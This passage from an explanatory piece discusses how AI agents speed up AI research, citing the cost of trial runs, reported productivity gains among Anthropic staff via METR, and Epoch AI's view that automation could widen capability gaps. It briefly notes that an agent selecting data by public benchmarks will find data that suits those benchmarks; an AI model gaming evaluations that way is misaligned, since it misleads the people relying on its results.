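But agents can't remove the other barriers. The 3,000 trial runs in the earlier example cost the same $4 million to $6 million whether a person or a program designs them. An agent that uses public benchmarks to choose data will quickly find data that suits those benchmarks, so private tests become more important. And an agent that tests only small models will find the recipes that work best for them, which may not be the best recipes for large models.

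The leaders also have the best agents. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, but METR's estimate of a doubled overall pace also suggests that AI speeds up the work. METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of data or compute for experiments would significantly slow Anthropic within a year, though its view changed during the study and it may have missed something.

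Epoch AI therefore expects that automated research could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stays the same. That seems the more likely outcome at the frontier. But cheaper research labour should still greatly help a company that only wants to match today's best data recipes, because agents can repeat work that once required a large, experienced team.
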